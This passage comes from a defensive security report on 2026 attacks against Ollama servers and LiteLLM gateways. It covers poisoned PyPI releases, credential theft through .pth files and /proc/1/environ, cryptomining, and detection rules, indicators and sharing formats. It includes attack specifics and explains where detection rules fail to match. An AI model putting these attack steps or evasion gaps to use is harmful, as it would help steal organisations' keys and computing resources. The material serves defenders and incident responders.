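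Elastic's *Ollama DNS Query to Untrusted Domain* rule addresses the same problem from the host, raising an alert when Ollama looks up a domain outside a short list. This would catch both the callbacks and a push to an unfamiliar domain. The list doesn't include Hugging Face, so downloads from there also trigger the alert. The rule misses attackers who use a bare IP address, because that causes no DNS lookup. Elastic gives the rule a low severity and a risk score of 21.

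| Activity | Outside connection (Elastic) | Over 120 requests in 5 minutes (Splunk) | Model management | Address as model name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's batch of 500 short prompts | No match | False alarm | No match | No match |
| Colleague pulls `llama3.2` from an unlisted laptop | No match | No match | False alarm | No match |
| Colleague connects through an unlisted public proxy | False alarm | No match | No match | No match |
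| Hacking tool of 12 June | Match | Probably missed | Missed | Missed |
| Computing time stolen from a hijacked office computer | Missed | Probably missed | Missed | Missed |
| SSRF through a model pull, from the internet | Match | Probably missed | Match | Match |
| CVE-2026-7482, from the internet | Match | Missed | Match | Match |

The fifth row has no good signature. Giving each user their own key at a gateway would help more, because the owner could see which colleague's key was busy all night and ask them about it. For the last two rows, a firewall that lets Ollama connect only to its official library would stop the callbacks and the push, even if no rule matched the request.

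### What honeypot counts measure

Much of the evidence about attacks on Ollama comes from honeypots, which show what attackers send and how soon they arrive. For *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) set up 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM servers. The first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

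Such totals are a poor measure of theft. Roughly three quarters of the requests to Lenhard's decoys just checked what the server offered, for example by asking for the list of models, and only about 6% of the addresses (680) asked a model to generate anything. GreyNoise counted 91,403 attack sessions over its four months, but 88% of them came from the two addresses that tested model endpoints, whose most common prompt was "hi". Address counts also don't measure the number of people, since the developer of the hacking tool used four addresses in three days, and one Tor exit can carry the traffic of thousands of users.

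A honeypot also can't show how often an attack works on real servers. It may accept a request that a patched server would refuse, and an attacker who recognises it may leave before trying anything interesting. Honeypots are normally open to the internet, so they don't capture abuse by someone already inside a company's network.

Rapid7's November scan comes closer to evidence from real servers, although some of the servers it found may also have been honeypots. Rapid7 read the servers' model lists and found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of the 7,675 (54.8%). Cornelißen reports that 3,091 had marker models with names such as `zzvitals-beacon` or `verif_sys`, and some of the names included the server's own IP address. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare IP address and port. At least 699 servers must have had both.

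A marker shows that a stranger could change the server, but not what else they did or whether they meant harm. The true share of servers that strangers have used could well be higher, because asking an existing model a question adds nothing to the server's list of models. Owners can run `ollama list` and investigate any model that nobody recognises, though a list with no unfamiliar models doesn't rule out stolen computing time.

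## LiteLLM: indicators from a poisoned package and an attacked gateway

A gateway makes stolen computing time easier to trace, but it puts a company's most valuable keys in one program. In 2026, attackers tried to steal such keys by poisoning the Python package of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, and by breaking into LiteLLM servers exposed to the internet.

### Why a gateway holds so many keys

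Suppose a company uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, plus its own vLLM server. Without a gateway, every application needs a key for each provider. LiteLLM is a gateway that receives all the applications' requests at one address. Each request carries a virtual key that LiteLLM issued. LiteLLM checks the virtual key and its spending limit, then forwards the request with the provider's real key.

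According to *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, a Microsoft report (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a gateway server may hold the providers' keys, the virtual keys, the master key that controls the gateway, and the address and password of its database. An attacker with a stolen virtual key can spend one team's budget, but taking over the gateway may give them access to the company's account with every provider.

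### Two poisoned releases in March

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) links them to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. The attackers appear to have used that compromise to steal publishing credentials. They uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, so LiteLLM's source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code.

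The releases carried the same payload but started it differently. Version 1.82.7 had it in `proxy_server.py`, and Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that a program therefore had to import LiteLLM to start it. Version 1.82.8 also added a file, `litellm_init.pth`. A `.pth` file normally lists extra folders for Python to search, but Python runs any line that begins with `import` as code. Python reads the `.pth` files in `site-packages` whenever it starts, so once 1.82.8 was installed, the next Python program on the machine would start the payload even if it didn't use LiteLLM.

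The payload collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted them, and sent them to models.litellm[.]cloud, a domain LiteLLM does not own.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the package, which could otherwise have stayed up much longer. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a Cursor code editor plugin that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, his machine soon ran out of memory. The payload had started another copy of Python, which read the same `.pth` file and started another, and so on. A transcript quoted by Willison (2026) shows that McMahon investigated with the AI model Claude, which found the file in a fresh download and suggested reporting it to PyPI's security address.

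Accounts differ on how long the poisoned releases were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, while Snyk puts the quarantine near 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM advises checking anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which covers both accounts.

The number of victims is also unclear. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives figures of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. SOCRadar labels these figures "reconstructed exposure", so they are better read as an estimate of who could have lost credentials than as a count of confirmed thefts.

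### What identified the March packages

LiteLLM published the versions, the added file and the two domains. Safety's *PyPI package with 3.6m daily downloads is compromised* adds the files that the payload left behind to survive a restart:

```
Versions     litellm 1.82.7 and 1.82.8
Added file   site-packages/litellm_init.pth (34,628 bytes, 1.82.8 only)
Domains      models.litellm[.]cloud   received stolen data
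             checkmarx[.]zone         supplied more malware
Left behind  ~/.config/sysmon/sysmon.py
             ~/.config/systemd/user/sysmon.service
```

A hash of `litellm_init.pth` identifies version 1.82.8 but not 1.82.7, which doesn't contain that file. Checking the package against its own hashes doesn't reveal the malicious file, because StepSecurity found it listed with a correct hash in RECORD, the file that lists each Python package's contents. The match means only that the file hasn't changed since the attackers packaged it. LiteLLM published hashes for 20 PyPI releases and 20 Docker images that it had checked and found clean, which defenders can use as an allowlist.

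Upgrading to a clean release can remove both the compromised version and the added file from an infected machine, though the attackers would still have the stolen keys. `pip show litellm` reports only the version installed now, and pip deletes `litellm_init.pth` during the upgrade because RECORD lists it. Installation logs, DNS logs and the two `sysmon` files are more reliable evidence.

LiteLLM's page includes community scripts that search the logs of automated builds for the two versions. By default, the scripts search only jobs from the current day. LiteLLM posted them on 25 March, a day after the attack, so everyone who used them from that page had to change the date first. The default window also ends at 12:44 UTC, more than three hours before the end of the period LiteLLM tells people to check.

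The search pattern also misses some installer output because it allows only one character between the name and the version. It matches pip's "litellm-1.82.8" but not "litellm==1.82.8", which uv prints, or "litellm (1.82.8)", which Poetry prints. With `[=\- (]+` in place of `[=\-]`, the pattern matches all three formats.

### An exact version and the next attack

Matching the exact installed version causes almost no false positives, because version 1.82.8 was malicious for everyone who installed it and PyPI does not let anyone reuse a deleted file's name. The few false alarms would come from searching text instead of installed packages, for example if the version number appears in a build log warning.

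The same precision made the match useless seven months later, when attackers published a malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 on 21 October 2026. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) lists three added files: `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`. `cook.pth` contains only the line `import cook`, which starts the credential stealer in `cook.py`. `sitecustomize.py` is a backdoor that fetches its server's address from a file on GitHub every hour, much as PoeLLM does with its poem. The stolen data went to www.litellm[.]dev.

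The version, file names and domain were all new, so none of March's exact indicators matched. Broader rules written in March could have done better. Both attacks used domains that resemble LiteLLM's own, litellm.ai, and this rule looks for others like them:

```
alert dns $HOME_NET any -> any any (msg:"Lookup of an unofficial LiteLLM domain"; dns.query; content:"litellm"; nocase; pcre:"/litellm(?!\.ai$)/i"; sid:1000015; rev:1;)
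```

Many companies probably give their own gateway a name like `litellm.example.com`, which would trigger the rule until an administrator added an exception. LiteLLM's documentation is also at litellm.vercel.app.

| Rule that a defender could have written in March | 1.82.7 | 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed version is 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 | Match | Match | Missed | Almost none |
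| File called `litellm_init.pth` | Missed | Match | Missed | Almost none |
| Lookup of either March domain | Match | Match | Missed | Almost none |
| Lookup of an unofficial "litellm" domain | Match | Match | Match | The company's own gateway |
| New `.pth` file that runs code | Missed | Match | Match | Some developer tools |
| Release less than a day old | Match | Match | Match | Every new release |

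The `.pth` rule needs a list of exceptions. For instance, virtualenv installs a file containing `import _virtualenv`, which has the same form as the attackers' `import cook`. A text rule that instead looked for `exec(base64.b64decode(`, copied from the March file, would have missed the October code. The October attackers also compressed their code, so `exec(` is followed by the name of the decompression function.

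The last row is a policy rule that makes everyone wait a day before installing a new release. It would have blocked all three packages, since PyPI removed each within hours. But it works only if somebody else installs the release first and notices the problem, and it also delays security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to build an exploit before users have upgraded, and has started a private registry that offers early access to the most severe fixes. A company could apply the waiting period to routine releases and let a person approve urgent ones.

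### Signed by the right company

After the March attack, LiteLLM started signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from. LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the October release. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May and never revoked. The key led the attackers to a GitHub token with control over all of the company's repositories. Checking the signature would probably have reassured a user, because it shows who built an image but not whether an intruder changed the contents.

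Comparing the release with the public source code would have revealed the change. Singh found one added line in the source package, `data = "cook"`, which was in no public commit and told the build tool to include the attackers' folder. But a strict comparison raises false alarms, because LiteLLM's build also adds a line to four configuration files in clean releases.

The October attack also affected users of the official Docker image, who had been safe in March because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October, the image itself contained the attackers' code. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that `latest` and `main-stable`, tags that many deployments follow automatically, pointed to malicious images.

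The poisoned package went up on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00. PyPI froze it at 13:23. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared 18 minutes later, too late to stop anyone installing from PyPI, but the Docker images stayed online for another 39 minutes after that.

### From a request to stolen keys and a miner

Gund and Maniath describe an intrusion that did not require a poisoned package. They think the attackers probably entered through two flaws in an exposed gateway, but they did not confirm this.

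LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some of these tools are programs that LiteLLM starts itself, and it has endpoints for testing them. CVE-2026-42271 let a user with a valid key run any command through those endpoints. CVE-2026-48710 is in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, and could let a request with a manipulated Host header past the login check. An attacker without a key could combine the two flaws to take control of the server. According to Umbrasec, LiteLLM 1.83.7 fixes the first flaw and Starlette 1.0.1 fixes the second.

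The attackers first stole the keys. Their code read `/proc/1/environ`, which on Linux contains the environment variables of process 1, usually the main program in a container. It picked out values with names such as "master", "token" and "password" and sent them to a server. If Python's own download function failed, the code tried `curl` and then `wget`.

Next, the attackers downloaded a program and saved it as `/tmp/python3` so it would look like Python in a process list. They checked for rival miners, deleted the rivals' scheduled tasks and prepared the processor for XMRig, the miner also used in ShadowRay 2.0.

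The environment variables also included the database password, which the attackers used in a short Python command to copy two of LiteLLM's tables. `LiteLLM_ProxyModelTable` holds the model settings, which can include providers' keys, and `LiteLLM_VerificationToken` holds the virtual keys. The attackers sent the contents out in small encoded pieces. They also added an SSH key to a service account so they could return even after the owner patched LiteLLM.

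Microsoft saw a different method on a server running RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with a language model. The attackers changed the application so that it sent them each provider key as users entered it. An owner who replaced the stolen keys before cleaning the server would have sent the attackers the new ones too.

Many gateways are easier to enter than Microsoft's case suggests. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz's honeypots have also recorded attacks on LiteLLM. An attacker who uses a default key sends a valid request, so a network rule for the Starlette flaw would not match it.

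### Microsoft's indicators and hunting queries

In June, Umbrasec noted that attackers were already exploiting CVE-2026-42271 but that nobody had published indicators from those attacks. It advised defenders to look for behaviour instead. Microsoft's report in late August supplied both indicators and ten hunting queries, which are searches that an analyst runs over past logs. This shortened example uses the query language of Microsoft Defender:

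```
DeviceProcessEvents
| where InitiatingProcessCommandLine has "litellm"
| where ProcessCommandLine has "/proc/1/environ"
```

The first line selects records of new processes. The second keeps those whose parent process has "litellm" in its command line, and the third keeps those whose own command mentions the file with the keys.

| Attackers' step | Published indicator | What a query looks for | If the attackers change servers and files |
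|---|---|---|---|
| Read keys from the environment | None | `/proc/1/environ` in a command | Query still matches |
| Send keys out | yosemite[.]jp, gobygo[.]net | The same domains | Both miss |
| Start the downloaded program | Hash of the installer script | Paths and names from this attack | Both miss |
| Prepare for mining | Two XMRig hashes | Command that unlocks processor settings | Query still matches |
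| Copy the key tables | None | Table names in a command | Query still matches |
| Add an SSH key | None | Command that appends to `authorized_keys` | Query still matches |

The table names are especially durable indicators because LiteLLM defines them and its database depends on them. But the query matches them only if they appear in a command, so it would miss the same Python code saved in a file.

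Some of the queries need work before anyone turns them into alerts. The query for the downloaded program matches any command that contains one of four terms, including "PORT". Defender's search ignores case, so `litellm --port 4000`, an ordinary way to start the gateway, would match. Microsoft probably meant "PORT" to match an environment variable that the malware used.

Another query flags Python commands that mention `psycopg2`, a common library for PostgreSQL databases. Simply installing the library with pip triggers it. Microsoft includes the same condition in a combined search that it says uses only high-confidence signals.

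Other queries are too narrow. The search for `/proc/1/environ` checks programs such as `sh` and `python3` but, like the published vLLM rule, omits `dash` and names such as `python3.13`. The query for known servers covers a mining pool but only checks connections from eight programs, such as `bash` and `curl`. It would miss the miner's own connections unless the miner had one of those names.

Gund and Maniath recommend combining signals. Some of the events their queries match are routine on their own, such as installing a database library or making an outgoing connection from a gateway. But if LiteLLM starts a command that reads the gateway's keys and then contacts an unfamiliar server, that sequence is hard to explain innocently.

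### What a list loses when someone copies it

The day after Microsoft's report, Gurucul's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) republished most of the indicators with ready-made searches for its customers. Microsoft's table gives each address a role, such as a server that received stolen keys (135.125.10[.]56) or part of a mining pool (47.86.197[.]116). Gurucul's list omits the roles and port numbers, so an analyst who gets an alert for the mining pool address can't tell from the list that the alert may come from an ordinary miner with no connection to LiteLLM.

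In the copy, Gurucul's search includes three public callback domains, oast[.]fun, oast[.]me and oast[.]pro, that Microsoft lists but leaves out of its network query. These domains will cause false alarms during security tests, as with the Interactsh rule for Ray.

Microsoft's table does not give the dates when Microsoft saw each address in use, Microsoft's confidence in each entry, or when to stop using an entry. Without the dates, an analyst searching old logs would not know how far back to look. Lists also change after publication. LiteLLM added checkmarx[.]zone to its March indicators two days after the attack, so a company that had copied the list on the first day had only one of the two domains.

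The table below lists five indicators with the context they need, including a confidence level and a review date. The last two columns are suggestions and are not part of the published lists.

| Indicator | Role | Seen | What a match means | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 installed | Malicious release | 24 March 2026 | Almost certain compromise | Not needed |
| models.litellm[.]cloud | Received stolen data | From 24 March 2026 | Very likely compromise | After a year |
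| 47.86.197[.]116 | Mining pool | Reported 26 August 2026 | Probably mining, by anyone | After a month |
| oast[.]pro | Callback service | Reported 26 August 2026 | An attack or a security test | Keep, but only for servers |
| 169.254.169.254 | Cloud metadata service | From 24 March 2026 | Usually nothing | Never block |

The last address is on Safety's list for the March attack because the payload requested credentials from it. Someone who loaded the list into a firewall without reading it could block their own company's software from that address, where it may get its credentials too.

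### Formats and organisations for sharing

People learned about the March attack mainly through web pages and a GitHub issue. FutureSearch (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the issue as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. The attackers had probably taken over the account, so users could no longer trust the project's usual place for warnings. Users opened a clean issue at 13:48 UTC.

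A package advisory is better suited to automatic use because it lists a package and its affected versions in a form that software can compare with everything a company has installed. The advisory for LiteLLM, PYSEC-2026-2, appeared at 16:15 UTC on 24 March, after PyPI had deleted both releases, so it was useful for finding machines that had already installed them and for blocking copies still held in companies' internal mirrors. Schaumann (2026) forwarded it to a security mailing list the next day in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

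Advisories have no standard place for a mining pool or a suspicious command. STIX, a common format for threat information, covers a wider range. This is how one of the March domains might look, without the fields that identify the record:

```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "description": "Receives data stolen by LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8",
  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'models.litellm.cloud']",
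  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-03-24T10:39:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2027-03-24T00:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 95
}
```

STIX can also record each sighting separately, with its first and last dates. It requires `valid_from`, but the description, confidence and expiry date are optional, so a list with as little detail as Gurucul's could be valid STIX.

TAXII is the usual way to move STIX records between organisations. A company's software connects to a TAXII server over HTTPS and requests everything added since it last connected. A subscriber would have received the second March domain this way without anyone rereading LiteLLM's page.

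MISP is a free platform on which organisations store indicators and share them with chosen groups. Each entry has a `to_ids` setting that marks whether it is suitable for automatic detection. An analyst could turn this on for models.litellm[.]cloud and off for the metadata address, which would remain available as background. MISP also has warning lists of well-known harmless addresses and domains, which help analysts catch mistakes before they reach a firewall.

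YARA rules can travel through the same channels.

In January 2025, the US agency CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a voluntary guide to reporting AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, with checklists of what to include. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have such centres, where members can exchange details they would not publish.

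A centre like this could have helped most with the gateway attacks. Between June and late August, some victims presumably had addresses and commands in their logs that other LiteLLM users could have searched for. The centre would have had much less time to respond to the poisoned packages. In October, LiteLLM noticed the malicious upload after about 80 minutes, and the last Docker image was gone about 80 minutes later. An emailed warning would often have been read too late to prevent an installation, but in time to tell the victim which keys to replace.
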